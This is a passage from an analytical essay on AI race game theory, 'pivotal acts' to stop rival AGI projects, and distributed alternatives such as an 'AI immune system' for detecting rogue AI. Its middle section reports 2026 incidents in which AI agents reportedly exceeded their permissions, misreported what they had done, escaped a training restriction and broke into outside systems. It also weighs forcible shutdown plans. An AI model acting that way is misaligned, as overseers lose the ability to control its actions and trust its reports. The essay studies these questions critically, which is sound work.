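| How likely is catastrophe? | 15 percent if the winner raced, zero if the winner paused | Equally likely whichever player deploys |
| What does the loser of a safe race get? | Anything from nothing to as much as the winner | Close to nothing |
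| What if the catastrophe would be worse? | Pausing becomes more attractive | The decision to deploy first stays the same |

Roussel and colleagues give a country a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if it loses safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, and C is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be. A country that pauses slows down but can still win, particularly if it started ahead or if nobody knows how hard superintelligence is to build.

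Suppose the two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and uncertainty about the technology is low (0.1, the paper's value). Under the paper's formulas, both countries race if C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. Above about 8.9, each does better by pausing whatever the other does. If the loser would keep 30 percent of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

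In the model, C depends on how bad the leaders themselves think a catastrophe would be. Someone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone would put C far above 8.9, but leaders may doubt the danger or care more about losing to a rival. The assumption that pausing removes all risk is also generous. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

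In Tan's model, AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it safely, deploying it costs I, and the chance that it is safe is π. Failure costs each player D. If the follower's share of the prize is S, the payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π). If S = 0, π = 0.85 and I = 1, a player will deploy first once AGI is worth more than about 1.18, whether D is 10 or 100. If the same player compared deploying with nobody deploying, it would wait until AGI was worth about 2.9 when D is 10, or 18.8 when D is 100. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by it.

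The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about waiting. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely, because it may still win and will have been careful. In Tan's model, holding back changes only who deploys. If the countries in Roussel and colleagues' model faced a 15 percent risk of catastrophe whoever won and however they behaved, C would cancel out of their choice too, and they would race whenever winning was worth more than losing.

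Tan's assumption fits a country that believes its rival will deploy within days, because by then its own restraint may achieve nothing, but it is less convincing for the years before that. Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer as researchers spend longer on safety, so two rivals who both waited would face less danger. Yet the players in his game cannot compare deploying now with both waiting. He defends this by saying that the race is already under way and that each side assumes the other will accelerate. American and Chinese officials may believe this, but an agreement that both sides could verify would be an attempt to change those beliefs.

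The cancellation also depends on both players being equally safe. If one believes that its own AGI has an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent, the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out, and that player has a reason to deploy sooner. With D at 10, the value at which it will deploy falls from about 1.18 to about 0.59. The players who most fear catastrophe and most trust themselves are then the quickest to deploy, which should worry anyone who wants a careful group to build AGI first.

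Tan expects smaller AI disasters to change little, because the winner would still take nearly everything, and he thinks voluntary pauses would fail for the same reason. His view of disasters would support Wentworth's doubts about demonstrations. In both models, however, rivals have less reason to race when losing is less bad for them. In Tan's model, splitting the prize equally removes the pressure to deploy first. A treaty in which countries only agreed to stop would leave that pressure in place, so diplomats may need to negotiate over who benefits from AGI as well as how fast anyone builds it.

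### What "in time" means

The sooner the deadline, the more damning the record of institutions is. Scher and colleagues report that some independent experts' median forecasts for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033, and they think superintelligence could follow within months or a few years. If 2028 is right, governments had about two years left at the end of 2026. The American funding ban came fifteen years after the bird flu dispute, and the first limits on strategic missiles came nine years after the hotline. A treaty that took even nine years would come too late.

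If governments had only two years, they would have to rely on measures that a few leaders could order quickly. For example, the United States and China could each order their own companies to stop the largest training runs. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, it would then take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up, which could give negotiators time to bring in other countries. Governments can therefore act in time before the final remedy is ready, as long as each measure lasts until the next one is in place. An estimate of q, the chance that institutions act in time, is too low if it counts only the chance of a complete treaty by 2028.

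Someone who expects AGI around 2050 has much less reason to doubt that governments will act in time, because even fifteen years of argument would leave almost a decade to act. But if governments wait until AGI looks close, they may be unable to enforce a treaty that depends on monitoring chips. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year, it will have fallen by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and inspectors might have to monitor ordinary computers. Nobody knows whether that trend will last so long.

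Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon give defenders of unilateral action their best reason to expect institutions to fail. But if those forecasts are right, a small group also has only about two years to find the people, money and chips it needs, which makes it less likely to succeed.

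## Pivotal acts: what they are and whether one could work

If governments have only a couple of years to act, a small group that hopes to prevent a catastrophe without them needs a plan it can carry out quickly. The usual candidate is a pivotal act, in which the first developer of AGI would use its system to stop every other project. Critics doubt that such an act is necessary or possible, though critics and proponents have often meant different things by "pivotal act".

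### How the term changed

Yudkowsky's term "pivotal act" appeared in 2015 on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and most people picked it up from context without reading the definition.

Originally, a pivotal event was anything, good or bad, that would still make a large difference a billion years later. An AI taking over the universe counted, and so did a technology that prevented this. This broad definition caused confusion whenever someone asked how hard a pivotal act would be, because destroying the world is much easier than saving it. In November 2021 an editor rewrote the page, with Yudkowsky's agreement, so that the term covered only beneficial acts.

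Arbital's *Pivotal act* explains the threshold with a deck of cards. Somebody deals until an ace appears, and humanity wins if the ace is red and loses if it is black. A card that changed the aces in the deck from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal. By this standard, neither curing cancer nor making a billion dollars is pivotal. Greatly enhancing human intelligence might be, even though it stops nobody from building AI. The dispute over unilateral action, however, is about acts that do stop other people.

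The page asks readers not to stretch the term "pivotal act", because researchers and their funders are tempted to. Someone who studies unemployment among truck drivers could call that work pivotal by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. People also use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years, but a delay qualifies only if somebody has a way to turn the extra years into lasting safety.

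In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one critic suggested dropping the term because it nudges people toward heroic plans. The critic gave the example of a nuclear power plant, which heroic firefighters might save in an emergency, but which is safe mostly because engineers build in many layers of defense to keep one failure from leading to the next. A defender of the term replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process will get humanity past the danger unless someone deliberately intervenes. The defender also thought that we can learn little about something so new from the history of other technologies.

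Much of this disagreement is about how quickly AI will gain power. Eli Tyre, whose view a commenter quotes in the discussion of *Boundaries Part 2*, points out that people can improve safety a little at a time if AI gains power gradually. If AI became overwhelmingly powerful within days, only a severe intervention would come soon enough. The word "act" implies the sudden case. Critch avoids that assumption in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, where he accepts that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to one agent bringing about all of it. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes the term "AI defense system" instead, which leaves open what the defense would look like.

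### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky's best-known argument that a pivotal act is necessary is in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He begins by claiming that other developers will follow the first. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build dangerous AI. He suggests that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the leading developers agreed to hold back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

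Anyone can make an AI safe by making it weak enough, but that does not solve the problem, because a less careful company may build a dangerous one six months later. Somebody therefore has to stop the other developers while there are still few of them. Yudkowsky thinks this takes great power, because the others do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. A cautious group that could stop them unaided would not need to wait for AGI.

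A system with that much power could turn on its makers as well as on their rivals. Its makers can't easily limit its abilities to the approved purpose, since a system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a reactor core, which melts down unless its design prevents it. He concludes that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning that no AI too weak to be dangerous could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Anyone who wants to perform a pivotal act must therefore first align a system that could kill everybody.

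The argument is fairly persuasive about what it would take to stop unwilling rivals, but weaker on whether they must be unwilling. If governments agreed to let inspectors into their data centers, an AI tool that helped the inspectors read the records would not need the power to overcome anybody. Yudkowsky answers that no such agreement would hold everywhere for long, so the conclusion depends on his pessimism about institutions, which a reader of the previous section may only partly share. His colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team also think governments could trace most of the important chips, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that chips are too widespread to control.

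*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records the reactions of eight alignment researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company. The need for a pivotal act was among the points they disagreed with most. They agreed that somebody has to end the period of acute danger, but not that a few people must do it through one discrete, unilateral action. They were divided over weak pivotal acts. Several accepted that none exist, but only under certain conditions, for example if the act must prevent any other AGI from ever coming into existence. Another thought that engineers might find a solution that doesn't need a powerful general-purpose agent. Eight people at one company are a small sample, and a rival's pivotal act would shut down their employer, among others. Still, they had thought hard about alignment and shared many of Yudkowsky's technical worries.

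Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He uses it to indicate roughly how much power an act would need, and he says he does not advocate it. It would require machines to work safely throughout an open and complicated world, and he considers aligning an AI for that needlessly difficult. He expects the public to find every real candidate outrageous, so he chose an example he could truthfully disown.

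That makes the example useful for testing alignment proposals. A researcher can ask whether a proposed method would work on a system of that strength, and many proposals fail immediately. But outsiders cannot check the rest of the plan. Yudkowsky has referred to an easier act without naming it, so they cannot tell whether it would avoid the problems of burning GPUs. He may have good reasons to keep it private, but a plan that nobody else has examined deserves less confidence than one that critics have searched for flaws.

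### Could a developer align a system for one task?

A pivotal act can fail because the system does not do what its developers intend, a state seizes the project, other people rebuild what the act destroyed, or the time gained is too short. Suppose a group had an even chance of getting past each obstacle, given that it had got past the ones before. Its overall chance of success would be one in sixteen, or about 6 percent, close to the 5 percent assumed for s in the earlier model. An alignment failure would be worse than the others. If police arrest the team, the attempt is over, but a misaligned system strong enough to perform the act could cause the catastrophe itself, so the risk of misalignment raises h as well as lowering s.

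Aligning a system for one task sounds easier than aligning it in general, because the system would only have to do its job and stop, not understand everything people value. Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out the task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks developers are not on course to manage even that. They have to train the system in safe conditions and then use it in dangerous ones, and they cannot learn from repeated failed attempts at stopping every rival. "AGI Ruin" is therefore an odd text to cite in favor of attempting a pivotal act soon, since Yudkowsky thinks the act is necessary but expects it to fail.

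Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers must get alignment right the first time a failure would be fatal, but he expects them to learn a lot from experiments and lesser failures beforehand. He also sees no reason for a sudden leap from weak to strong systems, since developers can keep training a system as it becomes more capable. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there are suggestive arguments for catastrophic misalignment but no particularly compelling argument that it happens by default. If Christiano and Shah are right, a group has a better chance of aligning its system, but its rivals' systems are also less likely to be dangerous, so there is less reason to stop them by force.

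Events in 2026 provide some evidence on whether developers can keep an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with software tools, within the limits of its task. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It was more deceptive in this way than its predecessor.

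It had also improved by becoming less likely to give up on hard tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A pivotal act would require both, because the system would have to overcome determined resistance from companies and governments while staying within the limits its developers had set.

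Other OpenAI models besides GPT-6.1 Astra have raised safety concerns. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on September 20 a different model, which was supposed to train without internet access, got past the restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training and other work with tools for its most powerful models. Earlier in the year, its agents had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that agents had accessed government websites in ways researchers said they should not have. In simulated tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, the released model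 GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks through software suppliers.

The agents seem to have been pursuing their assigned tasks too hard, or by forbidden means, and none of this shows that an AI system had the goal of taking over. A group preparing a pivotal act might also train a much narrower system than a commercial assistant and watch it more closely. OpenAI also found the problems, which supports Christiano's view that developers can learn from failures that don't kill anyone. But an alarm after 15 minutes is useful only if people can still undo what the system did in the meantime. As of September 2026, one of the best-funded developers in the world could not keep its newest model within the scope of ordinary office and programming work. That is a poor basis for trusting a similar company with a task it could attempt only once.

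### Would a state step in first?

A developer that has a system it can trust must still use the system before a government takes it away. Christiano argues that the plan usually requires a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. The developer may intend only to restrict powerful computers, but the same lead would let it dictate terms to every country. Governments would correctly see that lead as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to prepare the plan in secret and how strongly governments would respond.

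Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He has said he does not see how a developer would get into position to carry out such an act in anything like the present world, even if someone had solved alignment. He doubts that the owners or host governments of the leading AI companies would knowingly go along. The best he could imagine was the head of DeepMind forming an isolated team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. Another participant in that discussion replied that larger governments would be very tempted to seize the system from a small country, and that the small country would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure for destroying other people's property.

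A large state could protect the project better, but its rivals would then have a reason to attack. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* warns that a state facing permanent domination might decide that crippling the other side's AI project is its safest remaining option. Fear of interference also makes the alignment problem worse, because a team that expects a raid has a reason to use its system before it finishes testing. In *Pivotal act intentions*, Critch lists this pressure to act quickly among the drawbacks of planning a pivotal act.

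A developer could escape notice if its system went from harmless to overwhelming in a few days. That requires very fast progress in what the system can do as well as in what it knows. An engineer who joined the debate over Critch's criticisms pointed out that designing a solution is a small part of most hardware projects. Parts take months to arrive, and a batch of chips takes about 14 to 24 weeks to go through an existing factory. Prototypes then fail and engineers have to fix them. A superintelligent system might find methods that avoid most of this work, but nobody can plan around undiscovered methods. An act carried out entirely in software would be quicker, though it would have to reach offline computers and stored backups.

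Governments were also paying closer attention by 2026 than when Yudkowsky and Christiano wrote. The British institute was testing OpenAI's strongest models, so a company with a far stronger model could not assume officials didn't know such systems were possible.

### What would stop people from rebuilding?

Destroying equipment once would not be enough. When someone suggested wrecking every chip factory in the world, Yudkowsky answered that this would not count as a pivotal act, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation and face the same danger again. They might not even need to rebuild, because if the computation needed for a given level of AI keeps falling by two-thirds every year, old chips that are inadequate today could be sufficient within a decade.

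The act would therefore have to continue, with people or machines finding new chips and deciding which ones to allow. Ordinary processors can do some of the work of specialized AI chips, though less efficiently, and designers would look for products that fell just outside the enforcers' definition. If the definition were broad, the enforcers would destroy computers that hospitals and food supplies depend on, but a narrow one would leave loopholes. They would have to keep revising their rules for as long as the danger lasted, and their opponents would learn from each revision.

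This leads to the practical objection I find most damaging, because answering it makes the other obstacles harder to overcome.

One of Critch's readers pointed out that a team that permanently forbids the rest of the world to build certain machines, and enforces the ban against armies, is doing the work of a world government. The reader added that an AI able to do all of that safely would not be much easier to build than one that people could trust with everything. The original appeal of a pivotal act was that the system needed to perform only one bounded task, but governing the world's use of computers has no obvious boundary or end.

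Wentworth replied that a pivotal act need not involve military power or anger governments. As illustrations rather than serious plans, he suggested that an AI might persuade people, or release something that disabled the relevant chips, was very hard to remove and did little else. Persuasion on the scale required would itself be a way of ruling people, which raises the question of whether anyone should hold such power. The chip-disabling device might not keep working, because designers could try to build chips it failed to recognize.

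### Would the time gained be enough?

Time helps only if people use it to solve the remaining problem. Yudkowsky said that wrecking the chip factories would leave the world different ten years later, but not obviously better. The person who proposed it replied that ten years would be a great gain to anyone who expects AI to kill everybody within six months to two years, because they would have five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. But those years might be worth less than they appear if researchers have lost their computers and governments have moved their AI projects into secret military programs.

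Arbital describes an alternative that destroys nothing. A limited AI would learn to scan human brains and run them as computer programs, and its developers would use it to emulate fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers could do a century of work on alignment in less than four days. They might still fail, so this would not save the world by itself, but it would give them an advantage in the race with everybody else.

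The emulated researchers would think faster, but the rest of the world would not speed up. Much alignment research consists of training AI systems and seeing what they do, and a one-day experiment would feel like 27 years to the researchers. They would make the most progress on problems they could solve by thought alone. Even if they found a solution, somebody would still have to stop any developers who refused to adopt it, which would bring back the difficulties of enforcement.

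An AI that understood the brain well enough to copy it might already be too dangerous, because it would need broad scientific ability. Critics add that whoever can run human minds at great speed can probably also build AI that surpasses those minds. The proposal is less aggressive than burning GPUs, but it may still require a dangerous system, as Yudkowsky claims every pivotal act does.

### Christiano's alternative

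A person can be pessimistic about institutions and still reject pivotal acts, as Christiano does. He thinks the world might well respond to a recognized AI danger in a totally unproductive way, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence that people rise to a new challenge. He also thinks an agreement not to build powerful AI would require a kind of coordination that has often failed when the stakes were clearer. Yet he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided.

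He expects aligned AI systems to reduce the danger in several smaller ways, none of which has to end it alone. They could speed up alignment research and demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. They could also use up what he calls "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that would otherwise let an unaligned system grow explosively. For example, if ordinary systems had already found most of the security holes in the world's software, a hostile one would have fewer to exploit.

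This works only if useful systems arrive before overwhelmingly dangerous ones and stay safe enough to use. Christiano expects that they will, though he says he states most of his disagreements without argument. The agents of 2026 fit his prediction that lesser failures would come first. They also show that a system can be useful for research or security and still act outside its instructions, so developers could not simply trust its results. Christiano answers that people can check those results, because in almost every field verifying a solution is much easier than producing one.

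He and Wentworth disagree most sharply about the odds. Wentworth thinks that aiming for a unilateral act is multiple orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than aiming for a collective one, even after allowing for how others would react. That means at least a factor of a hundred, and since no probability can exceed 100 percent, the collective route would have at most a 1 percent chance. If the unilateral route has the 6 percent chance used in the earlier illustration, the collective one has at most 0.06 percent. Christiano thinks winning restrictions through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he still gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving overall. In his view, preferring to seize power through AI requires extreme confidence about the details of policy, and he doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify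 that confidence.

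## The costs of preparing to act alone, and the distributed alternative

Wentworth's estimate accounts for how other people would react to a group that aims to act alone. Critch thinks that people who favor pivotal acts usually start counting the costs too late, because a group must exist for years before it can act, and the people around it will notice its purpose. In *Pivotal act intentions*, posted in April 2022, he argues that planning such an act does harm even if the group never carries it out. Two months later he described another way to get the same protection, with many institutions each doing part of the work.

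### How an intention does harm

Critch objects to a plan in which an AI company uses AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. His definition of force covers anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, so it includes acts that injure no one. The company might wipe its competitors' data, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, flood the media with machine-written campaigns against them, or show them what it could do and tell them to stop.

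A company preparing to act alone has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. Critch expects these employees to distrust each other as well as neighboring institutions, which will then stop cooperating with the company. A few founders can keep up an "us against the world" attitude, but a large staff cannot, because its members barely know one another and some keep leaving for other employers. When a new hire questions the plan, colleagues may suspect that the newcomer will betray it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch describes this distrust from the chief executive's side. Employees willing to break into other companies for the greater good may have their own idea of what that is, and one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company.

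If the company gets a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defense. After years of waiting, they will want to "finally make a difference", and they may see a colleague who asks for another month of testing as one more person losing their nerve.

The plan also changes how rivals behave. Former employees will talk about it, and other developers will learn that if they come second, they may lose any say over the future and the chance to try their own ideas about safety. They may even fear for their lives, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong. Critch expects this fear to make them take more risks to come first.

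All of this is prediction. Critch names no AI company that adopted such a plan and suffered for it, and he says none of the successful ones seemed to hold this philosophy in 2022. Some of the harms depend on outsiders finding out about the plan. A company could try to keep it secret, but it would then have to watch its own staff more closely, which would worsen the distrust inside the company.

One reader doubted that the plan would affect the race much, because companies already have more than enough reasons to hurry. Tan's model of two rivals close to deploying AGI gives some support to both this doubt and the worry that the plan would speed up the race. Suppose deployment costs 1 and has an 85 percent chance of being safe. If the second player would keep 30 percent of the prize, each player rushes to deploy once AGI is worth more than about 2.9. If the second player expects the winner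 to shut it down and leave it nothing, that threshold drops to about 1.18. So a credible plan to shut everyone else down could speed up a race in which second place was still worth having. The reader would be right if second place was already worthless, because the plan would then change nothing.

The same reader raised a problem that Critch's advice may not solve. An aligned AGI working on any large, long-term task would have a reason to prevent the end of the world, which would ruin the task. It might therefore shut down dangerous projects whatever its makers intended, and competitors could fear this even from a company that sincerely rejects pivotal acts.

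### From "somebody must" to "we must"

Critch says he has heard the same argument for pivotal acts from dozens of people. They argue that AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually. They conclude that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

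He accepts both premises, but would replace "the group" with "the world" in the one about letting the other projects continue. The conclusion then no longer follows, because someone else might stop those projects. For instance, governments might do so through regulation, with help from the influential outsiders whom Critch hopes to persuade through demonstrations.

At least a dozen of the people who made this argument to Critch were serious. By his account, they thought AI labs should shut each other down by force "because otherwise it won't get done", which is the argument's missing premise. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Critch also posted *Pivotal act intentions*, a reader objected that such people are not committing a fallacy but are much more pessimistic than he is about persuading institutions. Telling them that stopping AGI is the United Nations' job doesn't help, the reader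 argued, if they have no way to make the United Nations care. The reader agreed with Critch about the harm the plans do. Critch has shown that the argument is invalid as people usually state it, but its defenders can make it valid by adding a forecast about institutions, which they would then have to defend.

Another reader on that forum questioned a premise that Critch accepts, arguing that a company with a safe AGI and a comfortable lead might protect people without closing anybody down. It could deploy vaccines against engineered viruses or announce that it would shut down any AI that attacked people. The reader later acknowledged a major limitation, which is that safety takes time and money, so a less cautious project might overtake the careful one.

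Critch thinks that advocates of pivotal acts conflate two ideas: that humanity should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, and that AI companies should plan to build this capability. He agrees with the first, giving as examples of emergencies an AGI that has leaked onto the internet and an irresponsible country that is building one unsafely. He suggests non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, which would disable electronics and do less damage to everything else than bombs. He disagrees with the second because the companies' rivals would fear them, and an AGI that helped to plan or carry out an attack might be deceiving its makers. A public agency with the same devices would frighten people too, but it would not be competing with the companies it could shut down.

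Yudkowsky replied that the shared capability sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He told Critch to go and create it, and until then regarded the idea as a fairytale about a brighter world. Critch conceded that, as an outside observer, he might bet on Yudkowsky's side, but he did not think it was productive to give up on mainstream institutions. His case against pivotal acts therefore depends on how much damage the preparations do and on whether pessimists are giving up too early, rather than on confidence in governments.

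Critch addresses pessimism about mainstream institutions in *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts*, which draws on conversations with about 100 people who worried about AI before it was respectable. He says at least 30 of his acquaintances had stopped trusting these institutions after being ignored or mocked by them. He compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining people's behavior by their fixed character when their circumstances explain it better. As AI improves, its dangers become easier to demonstrate, so the institutions' refusal to listen ten years ago is weak evidence about whether they will listen in the next ten.

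Readers drew opposite lessons from experience. One thought that older activists were pessimistic because they had seen more of how institutions work, and cited COVID-19. Another had found governments easier to influence during the pandemic than expected. A third recalled that nobody had listened twenty years earlier, and granted that the public might come to care about AI risk in general, but thought it would be much slower to accept the counterintuitive parts. The third reply seems strongest to me, because a government could take AI risk seriously and still choose a remedy that doesn't work. Critch may be right about why some people despair of institutions, but their forecast could be correct even if their reasons are bad.

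### Which route is more likely to work?

Wentworth mainly objects that Critch's *Pivotal act intentions* lists the downsides of acting unilaterally but never compares it with a joint effort. He says an opponent of unilateral acts has to show either that such an act would be so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for it would not lower that chance much more than aiming for a joint effort. Critch answered that Wentworth was analyzing the act and ignoring the intentions that lead up to it. Wentworth replied that he estimates acting alone is multiple orders of magnitude more likely to succeed. Wentworth is right that listing the downsides of one plan is not enough to choose between the two.

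His own comparison is hardly better supported. In that exchange he supports it only with the failure to ban gain-of-function research and his claim that acting alone is a far easier problem. He gives no probability of success for either joint or unilateral action. Even taken at face value, the gain-of-function example may show that governments are unlikely to stop AI development, but not that one company is a hundred times more likely to do it, especially if the company would have to hold off the world's armies.

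Even a correct ratio might not justify the attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that a joint effort has a 0.01 percent chance of success and a unilateral one has a 1 percent chance, a hundred times as high. If both fail, humanity still has a 20 percent chance of surviving for other reasons, such as alignment turning out to be easy. If the unilateral plan makes rivals hurry and cuts that 20 percent to 18, the loss of about two percentage points outweighs the gain of about one from the plan's better odds. The overall chance of survival then falls from about 20 percent to about 18.8, even if the attempt itself could never cause a catastrophe.

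Another participant had not seen a satisfactory account of how all these considerations balance, and thought something was off about how people find everyone else's plan more impossible than their own. This participant also pointed out that both sides could be right, since useful regulation might be very hard to get and a group that prepared to act alone might still make enemies and damage cooperation.

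Wentworth wrote in a later comment that, given how the past year had gone, he should lose some "Bayes points", an informal penalty for a poor forecast, though not necessarily many. He thought the world had moved marginally closer to governments stopping work on AI capabilities, but he still did not expect a ban. The record up to late 2026 fits his view, since governments have taken more steps on AI but none has prohibited building AGI.

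The two routes may also be less separate than this argument suggests. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenting on *Pivotal act intentions*, described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a dictator who ruled the world would need no technical skill. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and a plan with less of one needs more of the other. Critch liked this idea and said he had considered writing about a similar trade-off. The trade-off gives even a technically minded group a reason to seek allies, because a group with governments behind it could get by with a weaker and less general AI, which is easier to align and test.

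### Acting only if the chance arises

Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, suggested a compromise in the discussion of *Pivotal act intentions*. He agreed that people probably shouldn't found companies in order to commit pivotal acts. But if a good person who cares about the world happens to have an AI that could carry one out, he thought that person should perhaps take the opportunity. Being in that position would mean that powerful AI had arrived, that other developers were probably close behind, and that existing regulation was inadequate, since it had not prevented the situation.

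Another reader thought the discovery might reveal less than that. An AI might need a month to find a few bugs in common software and write something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If so, AI would not have become overwhelmingly powerful overnight, and there might be time to consult other people first.

Still, Alexander's distinction between founding such a group and acting when the chance arises can make sense. In the earlier invented case, institutions have a 10 percent chance of acting in time, and other routes offer a 20 percent chance if they don't, so humanity's overall chance of survival is 28 percent. Suppose that founding a group to act alone halves the institutions' chance from the day it starts work, which lowers survival to 24 percent. The group has a 10 percent chance of ever getting into position. If it does, its act has a 50 percent chance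 of success and a 20 percent chance of causing the catastrophe.

At that point, acting raises the chance of survival from 24 percent to about 57 percent. But founding the group lowers the chance of survival from 28 percent to about 27 percent, because nine times out of ten the group does the damage and never gets an opportunity to act. Someone could reasonably refuse to found the group but still act if they found themselves in its position.

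A widely accepted norm of this kind would also have drawbacks, because rivals would have to assume that any careful company might one day shut them down. Alexander did not expect the norm to speed up the race. He argued that bad people can attempt pivotal acts whatever the norms are, and that good people should be equally happy for any other good person to get there first. If an existing company had the same 10 percent chance of getting into position, the norm would raise the chance of survival from 28 percent to about 30 percent, provided it lowered the institutions' chance of success by only one percentage point. If it lowered that chance by about four points, the norm would no longer be worthwhile.

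Alexander admitted that "good" and "bad" are very simplistic categories, which weakens his second argument. Critch expects companies to race partly to apply their own theories of alignment. A company that thinks its competitor's theory is wrong has a reason to race even if it fully trusts the competitor's motives.

Another reader proposed combining the two routes. A research group would build safe AGI and try to convince governments to create the shared emergency capability, while keeping a unilateral shutdown as a backup. Someone replied that the group would then have to decide when to use the backup, and that the plan might easily amount to acting alone. Keeping the backup also makes honest persuasion difficult. When a company that could destroy every rival data center asks a government for new rules, the government will hear a threat even if the company doesn't intend one, and Critch counts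 threats as force.

### The pivotal process and the "AI immune system"

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak, safe AI could stop everybody else from building a dangerous one. He takes this as a reason not to rely on a single person, company or AI system for the whole solution. He distinguishes the outcome from the way people reach it, which can be a pivotal act by one institution alone or a pivotal process in which several states and companies each bring about part of the outcome.

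His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters is ready to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one company imposed all this on the world, it would be carrying out a pivotal act. In the distributed version, some organizations might design and build the emitters while others installed them in their own countries.

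Critch considers this safer because the world can change piece by piece. He also considers it easier, since nobody would set off alarms by trying to change everything alone, and no company would have to hire AI developers who, in Wentworth's terms, think like "villains". He acknowledges that coordinating so many institutions is very difficult and does not predict that they will succeed. He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough.

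Yudkowsky pressed for details. He asked what "way more secure" meant, who would run the emitters, and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence Critch envisioned against countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure that the people in charge would stay friendly to the citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague".

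This is a good reply to the example, because building the emitters in ten countries does not help an eleventh that never agreed to them, and if one country's device destroys a computer across the border, the harm to the victim is the same however many organizations helped to install it. But Yudkowsky assumes that the system would need a global dictatorship, and it might not. His MIRI colleagues' draft treaty supplies much of the detail he asked for, and its signatories would remain separate states. It also partly supports his complaint, since it relies in part on informants and allows members to disrupt projects in countries that refuse to join. A distributed process can be much less frightening than burning every GPU, but no one can judge whether a particular proposal is until its supporters write down the coercive parts.

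### Could the system recognize a rogue AI?

An emergency shutdown is useful only if somebody can tell when to use it. In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an engineer with a hardware and software background described how to protect a monitoring network from hackers. Many computers would inspect internet traffic. Each could send only short, encrypted alerts in a fixed format to a central machine, so an attacker who took over one could raise a false alarm but would struggle to seize the whole network. Each would also send a regular signal, perhaps a hundred times a second, to show it was still running. People would review every alert before anyone acted on it.

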